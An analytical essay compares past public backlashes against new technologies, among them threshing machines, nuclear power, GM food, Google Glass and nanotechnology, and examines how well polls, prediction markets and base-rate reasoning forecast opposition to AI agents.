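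Nobody planned the riots nationally. Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, found that news of them travelled through personal and trade contacts, and little through newspapers or the transport network, and that local organisers were important. They also found that the news that spread the riots was not about repression, which does not fit well with Griffin's emphasis on the lenient sentence. According to *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, the spread of unrest from place to place more than tripled the direct effect of local conditions.

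Poor harvests, low wages and meagre poor relief were hurting the same people at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the machines contributed to the riots. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared 9,674 parishes. They used old newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate machines, then matched these to records of riots. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes where they found no machine and 26.1 per cent where they found at least one.

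That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth addressed this by comparing parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay should therefore affect riots only by making machines rarer, and before 1830 clay parishes had about as much unrest as others. A parish entirely on heavy soil had about 0.033 fewer machines and 0.214 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. The ratio is roughly 6.5 riots for each extra machine, and the published estimates run from 6.4 to 6.6.

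The figure of 6.5 riots per machine can't be literally true. The records include about 600 machines, which would imply 3,900 riots, but only about 3,000 took place. The records probably undercount machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertisements that mentioned one. If the records include only one in nine machines everywhere, the true effect would be about 0.7 riots per machine. That is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish, so the evidence that machines caused unrest is good, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

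Machines caused less unrest where labourers could find other work. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land, because labourers there had no cow or grazing land to fall back on. Caprettini and Voth treat these results as suggestive, since the soil method does not work well on half the data.

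Many of the machines were also old. Farmers in some districts had used them for decades without any collective protest, and the attacks in West Sussex came almost 40 years after the county's first threshing mill. In 1825, people there would have seemed to accept the technology. They attacked the machines when jobs were scarce and Kent had provided an example.

The government sent troops, and the courts heard nearly 2,000 cases. The government hanged 19 people and transported about 500. Farmers who had raised wages in a panic soon cut them again. Yet few farmers dared to replace their machines while arson continued, and in many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the 1840s, so the labourers had delayed them by perhaps ten years.

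### Nuclear power

Electricity customers can't tell which power station supplied them, so hardly anyone chooses nuclear power the way a farmer chose a threshing machine. People who live near a reactor are bystanders. In the United States, a small circle of utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress ran the industry at first. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how new campaign groups and ambitious politicians broke up that circle in the 1970s and forced a new approach to regulation. In 1976 California barred new reactor sites until someone solved the nuclear waste problem.

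The accident at Three Mile Island followed in March 1979. Before it, Harris polls showed Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants leading opponents by 26 points. Shortly after the accident, the lead was one point. It recovered to 19 points by August, vanished for a time in the autumn around the release of the official inquiry's report, and stood at 12 in January 1980. These figures come from Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls. It suggests that one reason for the partial recovery was that people on either side could see the accident as confirming their view. Supporters noticed that nobody was hurt, and opponents thought that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

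Polls about a nearby plant seem to show a larger shift. In Gallup's *Nuclear Power Plant Fears*, 45 per cent of Americans opposed one in their area in 1976, 60 per cent in April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident, and 73 per cent in June 1986, two months after the Chernobyl disaster. But the first two polls were almost three years apart. Harris found 56 per cent opposed to a local plant in October 1978, and when another pollster repeated that question just after the Three Mile Island accident, the answers hardly changed. Much of the rise between Gallup's first two polls therefore probably happened before the accident.

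Accounts of how Chernobyl affected public opinion of nuclear power conflict. According to the American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Three Mile Island left Americans ambivalent and Chernobyl left a large majority firmly opposed. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, dates the growth of opposition to the early 1980s, when NATO and the Soviet Union were building up nuclear weapons in Europe, and sees little effect from Chernobyl. Gallup's polls can't settle this, since seven years passed between the second and the third. Eiser's postal survey fits Rosa's account better, since it found only a modest change after Chernobyl.

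The nuclear industry was in trouble well before either accident. *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (Energy Information Administration, 1983) gives the number of reactors that American utilities ordered each year and the number they cancelled.

| | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 38 | 41 | 28 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
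| Cancelled | 7 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 1 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 16 | 6 | 18 |

The seven cancellations in 1972 were the first of any American reactor order. New orders collapsed after 1974, and utilities had made 52 of the 100 cancellations before the year of the accident. They most often blamed lower demand forecasts, which contributed to about half the cancellations. In the early 1970s planners expected peak demand to grow by about 7 per cent a year, but by 1981 they expected 1.8 to 4.2 per cent. Trouble raising money contributed to 44 cancellations and changing regulations to 37, though no utility gave regulations as the only reason.

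Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, reach a similar conclusion. They add that interest rates peaked at around 20 per cent just as the accident happened, which was ruinous for projects that took a decade to build. They accept that the accident damaged the industry's credibility, because the industry had assured people that no such accident could happen.

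New safety rules raised costs, though nobody can say by exactly how much. After the accident, regulators issued no operating licences for ten months and began to require approved evacuation plans. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reported that the average plant by then took about twelve years to build, up from seven in 1970. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) broke down the cost of one standard reactor design between 1976 and 1987 and found that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, caused 72 per cent of the increase. Some of that came from rules that changed during construction and forced builders to redo work, and some came from poor planning. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident in those years.

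Utilities no longer needed many of the nuclear plants they cancelled. Coal supplied much of the power they did need, and American coal generation more than doubled between 1975 and 2000. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by replacing fossil fuels. By that reasoning, building a coal plant instead of a reactor caused deaths, and the people who breathed the smoke had no more choice about the risk than the reactor's neighbours would have had.

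People who live near working reactors often like them. Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy* describes nine national surveys of plant neighbours, the latest of which again found support. In Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion 2026* (2026), 58 per cent of Americans had a favourable impression of the plants nearest to them and 22 per cent an unfavourable one. The firm's sponsors include private companies and governments, and neighbours may work at the plant or benefit from the taxes it pays. Still, these results contrast sharply with the polls of 1979 and 1986, which asked about a plant that did not exist yet. People seem to find a proposed reactor much more alarming than one that has run nearby without trouble for 30 years.

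### Genetically modified food in Europe and America

In February 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling a purée of genetically modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled as genetically modified and was cheaper by weight than conventional purée. George Bruening and J. M. Lyons reported in *California Agriculture* in 2000 that the shops had sold more than 1.8 million tins by early 1999. In many branches the modified purée outsold the conventional kind until its sales dropped sharply in autumn 1998.

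The tomatoes had not changed in those two and a half years, but other things had. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, after ministers had spent years insisting that beef was safe. That autumn, ships from the United States began to bring in modified soya mixed with ordinary beans. Soya goes into a large share of processed foods, so shoppers could no longer tell whether they were eating the modified kind. They had been users of the purée, which they could choose not to buy, but they were recipients of the soya because they could not easily avoid it.

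Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against the imports, and companies made their work easier. Monsanto, which developed the soya, ran an advertising campaign in Britain in summer 1998, and its own polling that autumn showed public support collapsing. In August the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that genetically modified potatoes had harmed rats. His institute suspended him, and when other scientists took his side in February 1999, newspapers covered the story heavily for weeks. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, later judged his experiment flawed.

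Supermarkets then acted faster than any legislature. The frozen-food chain Iceland had promised in 1998 to keep genetically modified ingredients out of its own-brand products. By spring 1999 the larger chains and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé were following. In July, Greenpeace activists cut down a field of genetically modified maize in Norfolk, and a jury later acquitted them of criminal damage.

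Governments were the last to act. The European Union approved no new modified crops after October 1998, and in June 1999 five member states declared that they would block approvals until the Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The halt lasted until May 2004, when the European Commission allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn under the new rules. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade law. European farmers still grow very little modified food, but they feed their animals large amounts of imported modified soya. Shops need not label the meat or milk from these animals, and opposition has centred on modified food that shoppers can recognise.

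Americans ate the same soya with little protest, partly because few of them knew they were eating it. The Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1992 that modified food needed no special label, and in polls from the early 2000s only about a quarter of Americans thought they had ever eaten any. Americans also had not just lived through BSE. A team led by George Gaskell compared American and European surveys and reported in *Science* in 1999 that Americans trusted their food regulators more than Europeans did.

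Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins (2003) put more weight on institutions. European campaigners could win by persuading a few national governments, because a minority of states could hold up an approval for all of them. American campaigners had no similar way to stop an approval. By 1999, genetically modified varieties also covered about half of American soya fields, so farmers stood to lose from a ban.

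These explanations work together, but the institutional one has an advantage because people disliked modified food in both America and Europe, and Europeans had more ways to act on that dislike. Americans were never enthusiastic about it, and large majorities told pollsters that they wanted labels. In 2000 food companies recalled taco shells that contained a modified maize approved only for animals. More trouble seemed likely, but the protest soon faded. Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, and Congress replaced it two years later with a weaker national one.

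### Google Glass, 2013 to 2015

Google Glass was a glasses frame with a tiny screen and a camera. From 2013 Google sold it for $1,500 to early adopters. Most people who objected to Glass had never worn it. The 5 Point Cafe in Seattle announced a ban in March 2013, before the first buyers received theirs, and other bars and cinemas followed. Eight members of Congress wrote to Google in May to ask about privacy. In February 2014 people in a San Francisco bar confronted a woman who was wearing Glass, and someone ran off with it.

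Everyone in the bar had a phone that could film, but people usually have to hold a phone up to film with it. Glass pointed wherever its wearer looked. Google replied that the screen lit up during recording, but this did little to reassure people who did not know what the light meant. Glass benefited its wearer but exposed everyone in view to being filmed.

In 2014, Tamara Denning, Zakariya Dehlawi and Tadayoshi Kohno studied reactions to glasses like Google Glass by sitting in cafés with a mock-up and interviewing 31 people nearby. Most were either indifferent or negative, and many wanted the wearer to ask permission before recording. The indifferent reactions matter because press coverage of Glass was largely about confrontations. If a backlash requires many people to act, Glass met a very small one, with no mass protest or sizable campaign.

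Google barred facial recognition apps from Glass and advised early users not to be "creepy or rude". It stopped selling Glass to the public in January 2015, though it later sold a version to factories and warehouses until 2023. Glass was also expensive, ran down its battery quickly and did little that a phone could not do, so it might well have failed even if bystanders had not objected.

Camera glasses have since returned. Meta and EssilorLuxottica sold about two million pairs of their Ray-Ban glasses between October 2023 and early 2025. These can film strangers just as Glass could, but they cost far less and look like ordinary sunglasses. In 2024 two Harvard students used them to identify passers-by from their faces, which caused alarm online but did not stop the sales. People may be more tolerant now partly because they accept the glasses and partly because they don't notice the camera.

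### Nanotechnology, the backlash that did not come

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, where familiar substances can behave in unfamiliar ways. By the early 2000s it seemed to be heading for the same backlash as genetically modified food. It was new and invisible, large companies and governments were investing in it, and nobody knew much about its effects on health. Critics already had a frightening image, "grey goo", a swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves until they consume everything. In 2003 the ETC Group, which had campaigned against modified crops, was calling for a moratorium. That year Anisa Mnyusiwalla, Abdallah Daar and Peter Singer warned that research on ethics had to catch up or the technology might be derailed.

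Surveys did not support the gloomier forecasts about nanotechnology. Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie (2004) surveyed 1,536 Americans, more than 80 per cent of whom had heard little or nothing about it. They found that 40 per cent expected the benefits to outweigh the risks and 22 per cent expected the reverse. Terre Satterfield and colleagues (2009) combined 22 surveys from several countries and found that people who saw greater benefits outnumbered those who saw greater risks by three to one. These results do not fit the classic account of perceived risk, which predicts that people will fear an unfamiliar technology.

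Satterfield's team was still cautious, because 44 per cent of people were unsure and might easily change their minds. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2009) thought they could predict how. When they gave some participants a short, balanced description of possible risks and benefits, opinion split along cultural lines. People who valued free markets saw more benefit, and people who worried about inequality saw more risk. Kahan's team forecast that the public would divide in the same way if nanotechnology became widely known. The forecast remains untested because nanotechnology never did become widely known.

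An incident in March 2006 came close to triggering a backlash. About 100 people in Germany fell ill after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and several went to hospital with fluid in their lungs. The makers withdrew it within days. Investigators then found that the spray contained no nanoparticles, and public interest faded. Some opponents remained active, but almost nobody joined them. Activists disrupted a series of public debates in France in 2009 and 2010, and in 2011 a group opposed to technology sent a bomb that injured two professors at a Mexican university.

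Nanotechnology may have avoided a backlash for several reasons. The term refers to a size range that covers sunscreen, computer chips and stain-resistant trousers, so campaigners had no single product or company like Monsanto to attack. Most early products benefited the people who bought them. Food companies remembered the backlash against genetically modified crops and were wary of the word "nano". Governments and universities also held citizens' panels, hoping to air worries early, but these reached too few people to explain why millions of others stayed calm.

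Scientists' own attitudes may have helped more, because experts who admit their doubts leave campaigners less to expose. Dietram Scheufele and colleagues (2007) found that nanotechnology researchers were more worried than the public about new pollution and health problems. The EU began requiring the word "nano" on cosmetics labels in 2013, and shoppers showed little sign of minding.

In 2006, Arie Rip called the fear that the public would be afraid of nanotechnology "nanophobia-phobia". Rip argued that scientists had drawn a general law about public reactions from genetically modified food. The best explanation for the public's calm seems to be that nanotechnology had no single vivid target, though one case cannot prove it.

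### The cases compared

| Technology | Who objected | What set it off | How fast it grew | Who organised it | What firms and governments did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines | Labourers, as recipients | Scarce winter work and the example of Kent | Three months, after decades of use | Local gangs and craftsmen | Troops and trials; some farmers gave up machines | Machines rare in many districts until the 1840s |
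| Nuclear power (US) | Neighbours and campaigners, mostly bystanders | Local plans, then Three Mile Island | Several years | Campaign groups and politicians | Stricter rules; utilities cancelled orders for many reasons | No new orders for about 30 years; support later recovered |
| Modified food (Europe) | Shoppers, as recipients | BSE, then unlabelled soya | About three years | Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, then supermarkets | Shops removed ingredients; the EU halted approvals | Approvals resumed in 2004 with labels; few crops grown |
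| Google Glass | People in view, as bystanders | The hidden act of filming | Weeks, from the first publicity | Hardly anyone | Google restricted apps and issued advice | Withdrawn in 2015; similar glasses now sell well |
| Nanotechnology | A few activists | Nothing that lasted | It did not grow | Small groups | Public panels; some labels | In wide use |

In all four backlashes, most of the people who objected had not chosen the technology. Imposing a technology on people is not enough to provoke a backlash, though. Sunscreen particles end up in rivers shared by people who never bought sunscreen, and those people did not protest.

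### Why famous cases mislead

*Innovation and Its Enemies*, by the Harvard innovation scholar Calestous Juma, is the best-known survey of disputes over new technologies. The Belfer Center lists its case studies as coffee, the printing press, margarine, farm machinery, electricity, mechanical refrigeration, recorded music, and genetically modified crops and animals. Every chapter covers a case of resistance, according to TWAS, the World Academy of Sciences.

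Juma concluded from these cases that opposition is most likely when people expect the risks soon and the benefits much later, according to a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2016). He also argued that tension rises when people think a few will gain while many bear the risk, according to the summary in Weatherhead Center's *Innovation and Its Enemies*. Both rules fit modified soya very well, but they also fit nanotechnology in 2003, when the benefits were mostly promises and the likely winners were a few large companies. Because Juma's book covers only disputes, it can show what they have in common but not how often the same conditions led to no dispute.

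Caprettini and Voth found threshing machines in about 510 parishes. Roughly 135 of those had a riot, and the other 375, nearly three in four, did not, even though this was the worst wave of riots in English history. Historians naturally write about the parishes that rioted, so a reader who knew only those would wrongly think that a threshing machine normally led to unrest.

Other surveys have the same fault. The Pessimists Archive, an online collection of newspaper clippings, gathers past panics about bicycles, novels and the telephone. Most look silly now, so a reader may dismiss all such fears, though fears of asbestos and leaded petrol were correct. *Resistance to New Technology*, which Martin Bauer edited in 1995, did better by comparing nuclear power and biotechnology with information technology, which had met much less organised opposition. Three technologies are still too few to estimate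 how often new technologies meet a backlash.

Juma told an interviewer that he wrote the book because very few new technologies are ever put to use. These surveys miss the much larger group that is never used, most of which fails because the products are too expensive or nobody wants them. If a product meets some hostility and then disappears, as Glass did, people tend to blame the hostility for its failure. That error makes backlash look more powerful than it is, and the choice of cases makes it look more common.

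A fairer sample would include every technology that worried people in advance, whatever happened afterward. Nanotechnology would be in it, and so would the radio tags that shops put in clothes. In 2003, privacy campaigners called for a boycott of Benetton over its plans for the tags, and the company backed away. Large clothing chains now use the tags routinely, and most customers don't know they are there.

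## How well a backlash can be forecast

A forecast of backlash is useful only if someone can later check whether it came true. It has to specify an outcome, a place and a date, and preferably the poll or official record that will be used to check it. "The public will turn against AI agents" specifies none of these. The table gives four checkable versions of that forecast. They are invented, but the current figures in brackets are real.

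| Outcome | Testable forecast, by 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|
| Poll level | Gallup reports that at least 50 per cent of US adults think AI does more harm than good (39 per cent in 2026) |
| Refusal to use | YouGov repeats its shopping question, and at least 65 per cent of Americans would not let an AI shop for them at all (56 per cent when it last asked) |
| Organised action | At least 10,000 people march in one US city to demand limits on AI agents, by the police's count |
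| Law | At least one US state bars its agencies from using AI agents to answer benefits calls |

A forecast of backlash can depend on which poll it uses. In 2025 Gallup found that 31 per cent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, while 12 per cent thought the reverse. But Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI's future, cites a poll by the analyst David Shor from about the same time in which optimists led pessimists by roughly four points.

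Small differences in how a forecast is worded can determine whether it is right. A forecast that Maine's legislature would pass a moratorium on large data centres would have been right, even though the moratorium never became law. In April 2026 the state's House voted 79 to 62, and its Senate 21 to 13, to pause approvals of data centres using 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026). Governor Janet Mills then vetoed the bill, arguing that it would hurt a part of the state that needed an economic boost. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override the veto.

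Panels of professional forecasters run into the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, when the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Both groups gave a 50 per cent chance that this would happen by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

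Even an event that clearly happens may matter less than the forecaster expected. In August 2025, Tucson's council voted 7 to 0 against a large data centre, but the developers went ahead through the county and with a state utility approval.

### What each method has got right

Comparisons with earlier technologies led many researchers to expect a backlash against nanotechnology that never came. They were wrong partly because people remember the technologies that caused disputes and forget those that didn't. Such comparisons worked better for data centres, where few people foresaw the opposition. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, predicted in 2025 that local opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway some elections in 2026. State of AI Report's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics* explains that the prediction rested on AI's growing resemblance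 to heavy industry, with its land deals, substations and permits. That comparison was based on what neighbours would have to live with, which turned out to matter more than the newness and invisibility that the nanotechnology comparison relied on.

The prediction was still vague. It could count as correct if a campaign advertisement, a debate or a candidate's platform showed that a project had materially shaped a race. But an advertisement shows only that a candidate thought the issue would win votes. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction "partial" because the report came out before the November elections.

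Scores on the dread and unknown scales predict well which hazards people will call risky and want regulated. There is little evidence that they predict marches or votes, and nobody has collected them for AI agents. They also record attitudes at a single point in time, and those attitudes can change. Robotaxis would probably score higher on dread than most other agents, yet support for them in San Francisco rose by 23 points in under two years.

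Polls predict well when the poll question is close to the decision people will face, as it was for the data-centre ballots. Questions about AI in general don't correspond to any decision.

Survey experiments describe a situation to people and randomly vary its details, so they can test reactions to agents that don't exist yet. Switzerland provides an unusually good check on this method because some towns used to hold secret ballots on which immigrants could become citizens. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto (2015) showed survey respondents invented applicants and compared their choices with the earlier votes. The best version of the survey estimated the effect of each characteristic, such as country of origin, to within about two percentage points on average. Estimates from a sample of students were much less accurate. These results are encouraging for forecasting a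 vote on AI agents, but the Swiss voters already had a ballot in front of them, and a survey experiment can't show who would collect the signatures needed to get one.

### Panels and prediction markets

The clearest test of a forecasting panel on public concern is a 2025 survey of 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and the panel forecast what share would name computers or advancing technology by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 2 per cent. The actual share was about 0.6 per cent, up from about 0.4. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, which combines many people's forecasts, gave 1.15 per cent, which was closer but still too high.

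The same panel overestimated public worry and predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. Some of the forecasters with the highest estimates of worry had expected a surge of concern about jobs and AI safety. People who spend all day thinking about AI may overestimate how much others think about it.

Later forecasts have come down. In August 2025, Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) put the share for January 2028 at 19.3 per cent. By July 2026 forecasters had cut it to 11.7 per cent, which would still be more than ten times the level of late 2025. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third among the 421, acknowledges in Planned Obsolescence having overestimated public concern in 2025. Cotra's median for December 2026 is 2 per cent, with a one-in-five chance of 7 per cent or more.

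Forecasts on a related question were also too early. Metaculus' *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States* (2023) had a median date of 26 April 2026 in July 2025. Two months later, the median was 8 December 2026.

Markets and panels on new laws have less of a track record. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a consensus forecast of a 1 per cent chance that Congress would regulate AI before January 2026, which was a safe answer with only 26 days left. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026* reproduces a market from Kalshi, an exchange where people trade on future events. The market's rules are a good model because they list the kinds of restriction that count. One is a law that stops products built on language models from interacting with customers or acting on the web, which would cover most software agents. BetaPoly's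 *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027* shows a similar market on Polymarket, another exchange.

Polymarket's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027* put the chance of a moratorium at 92.5 per cent in mid-May, three weeks after the Maine veto. Traders had good reason to be confident, since Virginia, Illinois and New York were weighing similar measures, according to McGuireWoods' *Maine's Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026). The market's rules, reproduced in Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027*, also accept a law "anywhere in the United States". New York State paused construction in July, but the market pays out only if a bill becomes law. Only 260 people had traded, for about $38,000 in total.

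Manifold, where people bet play money, has even thinner markets. *Major protest against automation/AI dev. by 2028* drew 23 traders. It requires 500,000 demonstrators anywhere in the world, but a smaller crowd counts if it "appears to be massive" for the country's population. *What will the dominant theme(s) of the first AI protest* covers the first AI protest with more than 100,000 people. Its 15 traders put job losses at 45 per cent and human extinction at 5 per cent. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027* is the question closest to AI agents themselves.

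| Event | Probability (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law restricts language-model products by 1 January 2027 | 32 (March 2026) | Solflare |
| Federal AI safety law by the end of 2026 | 27 (May 2026) | BetaPoly |
| Data-centre moratorium somewhere in the US by the end of 2026 | 92.5 (May 2026) | Polymarket |
| Head of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet commits to specific limits on AI autonomy before 2027 | 10 | Metaculus |
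| US, UK or EU restricts the release of an AI system by 2030 | 50 (June 2026) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Protest of 500,000 against automation or AI by 2028 | 71 | *Major protest against automation/AI dev. by 2028* |

Anyone can score such probabilities once the outcomes are known. The Brier score squares the difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If no protest of that size takes place, a forecaster who said 71 per cent scores 0.50 (0.71 squared) and one who said 10 per cent scores 0.01. Separating skill from luck takes dozens of questions, and there have been far fewer on public opposition to AI. The *State of AI Report* has graded 69 forecasts on all subjects since 2018 and counted 33 as correct, but it attached no probabilities to them, so its 48 per cent hit rate could reflect good guesses about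 unlikely events or poor guesses about likely ones.

The Manifold question *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2025, according to Gallup* stood at 20 per cent, and the share of Americans who saw more good than harm in AI fell from 13 to 12 per cent. The follow-up, *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup*, shows that even a precise question can contain a mistake. It resolves "yes" if the 2026 figure is higher than in 2024, "i.e. 13% or higher". But the 2024 figure was itself 13 per cent, so a result of exactly 13 would meet the stated threshold without being higher than in 2024.

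### Why concern is a poor guide to opposition

Forecasters often assume that people who see more risk in a technology will oppose it more. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested this for military AI with a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate six military uses were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated AI's general benefits and its risks, such as unemployment, loss of control and threats to humanity's existence.

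People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support, after controlling for perceived benefits, attitudes to military force and other factors. Each extra point of perceived benefit went with 0.45 points more.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people want their own army to have AI precisely because they think it is dangerous and expect rivals to use it. Others may regard AI as important, and so rate both its risks and its benefits highly. A third possibility is that some respondents tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. That habit could also explain why, contrary to the researchers' prediction, people with more confidence in the international order were more supportive. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't separate these explanations. Under any of them, a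 high risk score would be an unreliable sign of coming protest.

Support depended more clearly on what the AI does and who controls it. The system that kills without human intervention had the least support in every country. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions supported that system less than others did, but their support for the six uses taken together was nearly the same. A measure of general worry about AI would not have shown this difference.

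Polls can also elicit opinions on subjects people seldom think about. When the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the "Public Affairs Act", about a third gave an opinion, although no such Act existed. Opinions about AI are more real than that, but people can still answer a question about AI without caring much about it. Bull reported that 64 per cent of Americans told AP-NORC in October 2026 that AI was developing too fast. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top priorities that month were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

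Once someone has called a vote, polls that ask people directly about an issue still help forecast the result, because voters also face a direct question on the ballot. The concerns people raise without being asked are a better guide to whether anyone will call a vote.

### Geoffrey Miller's moral backlash

In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made the best-known argument that a backlash could slow AI. Most people forecasting when AI would match human abilities considered how hard the technical problems were and assumed that talent and money would keep flowing. Miller argued that both depended on AI researchers being respected, and that if the public came to see their work as evil, they would lose staff, investors, suppliers and political support, making human-level AI much less likely by 2043.

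Miller argued that visible harms will turn AI into a moral issue, and he expected the main triggers to be unemployment, sexual uses of AI, and violence. He thought that sacked lawyers, accountants and programmers would make formidable organisers because they are educated, politically active and would suddenly have time. One reader objected that ageing populations might keep workers scarce, and another that people feel ashamed to admit they lost a job to a machine.

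Fear about jobs has grown as Miller expected. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of US workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose by seven percentage points in a year to 27 per cent. But most workers don't share the worry, and the figure measures fear rather than actual job losses. Miller expected this trigger to take between five and 20 years, so it is too early to call him wrong.

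The other two triggers have had narrower effects. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children. The outrage was intense but limited to one product. Later that year the United States reportedly used AI to help choose targets for its air strikes on Iran, and there were reports of civilian deaths. Voters cared a great deal about the war, but people can oppose a war without blaming the software used to choose targets.

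Next, Miller argued that stigma would drive researchers away. He reasoned that people who study contentious subjects such as behaviour genetics are used to hostility, whereas AI researchers are used to admiration and could easily move to other computing jobs. The evidence so far is against this premise. In 2025 Meta offered a few AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million, which suggests that companies were competing for talent and that researchers had little reason to leave. Some have resigned because they feared the dangers of AI, but there is no sign that many have left out of shame.

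Miller also expected investors to leave and suppliers to refuse to deal with a tainted industry. By Epoch AI's figures, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's sales multiplied by 12) reached $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had made about $6.4 billion a year earlier. Customers who dislike AI are evidently still buying it. Miller listed chip makers, banks, landlords and caterers among the suppliers who might pull out. Opponents have had most success in withholding land for data centres, which he didn't list.

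For the last step, from stigma to law, Miller pointed to chemical weapons, which governments banned after the public had seen their effects in the First World War, and to human cloning in the 1990s. One reader warned that AI could become a partisan issue instead, and Miller replied that he had trouble imagining otherwise. They were largely right. In October 2026 most Democrats said AI was bad for society and about half of Republicans said it was good. Governments have restricted AI in some cases, but the June order against Anthropic's models was an export control, a national security measure that does not depend on public stigma.

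One reader objected that people might realise AI threatened their jobs only when it could already do them, and by then a strike would be useless. Recent AI progress has strengthened this objection. The best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, rose from about 24 to 41 per cent during 2025, while the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem rose by less than one percentage point.

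Miller also asked his Twitter followers how likely a strong, organised backlash was within 20 years. Of the 1,106 who chose a probability, 69 per cent put it above 20 per cent. He warned against reading much into this, since only about 1 per cent of his 124,000 followers had voted and most of his followers were male, college-educated Americans. The 69 per cent could also include people who thought a backlash was unlikely, such as anyone who put the chance at 25 per cent.

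### A worked forecast

Suppose an American city starts using an AI agent to answer its benefits line in January 2027, and a forecaster is asked whether the city council will vote by 31 December that year to suspend or end the agent's use.

Forecasting starts with a base rate, which is how often the event being forecast happens in similar cases. Suppose there were a complete list of the AI agents that companies and public bodies have put in contact with the public. If officials suspended one in 100 of them within a year, the base rate for suspension would be 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99.

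The forecaster then adjusts the odds for the features of the particular case. If local news named a victim in 80 per cent of the cases that ended in suspension and 20 per cent of the others, a forecaster who learns that it has named one should multiply the odds of suspension by four. The table shows the same calculation for the other features, and repeats it with half the base rate.

| Feature of this case | Suspended agents with it (%) | Other agents with it (%) | Multiply odds by | Running estimate (%) | With half the base rate (%) |
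|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | – | – | – | 1 | 0.5 |
| Callers did not choose the agent | 90 | 45 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Local news names a victim | 80 | 20 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| A staff union already opposes the agent | 75 | 25 | 3 | 20 | 11 |
| The council can cancel the contract | 90 | 30 | 3 | 42 | 27 |

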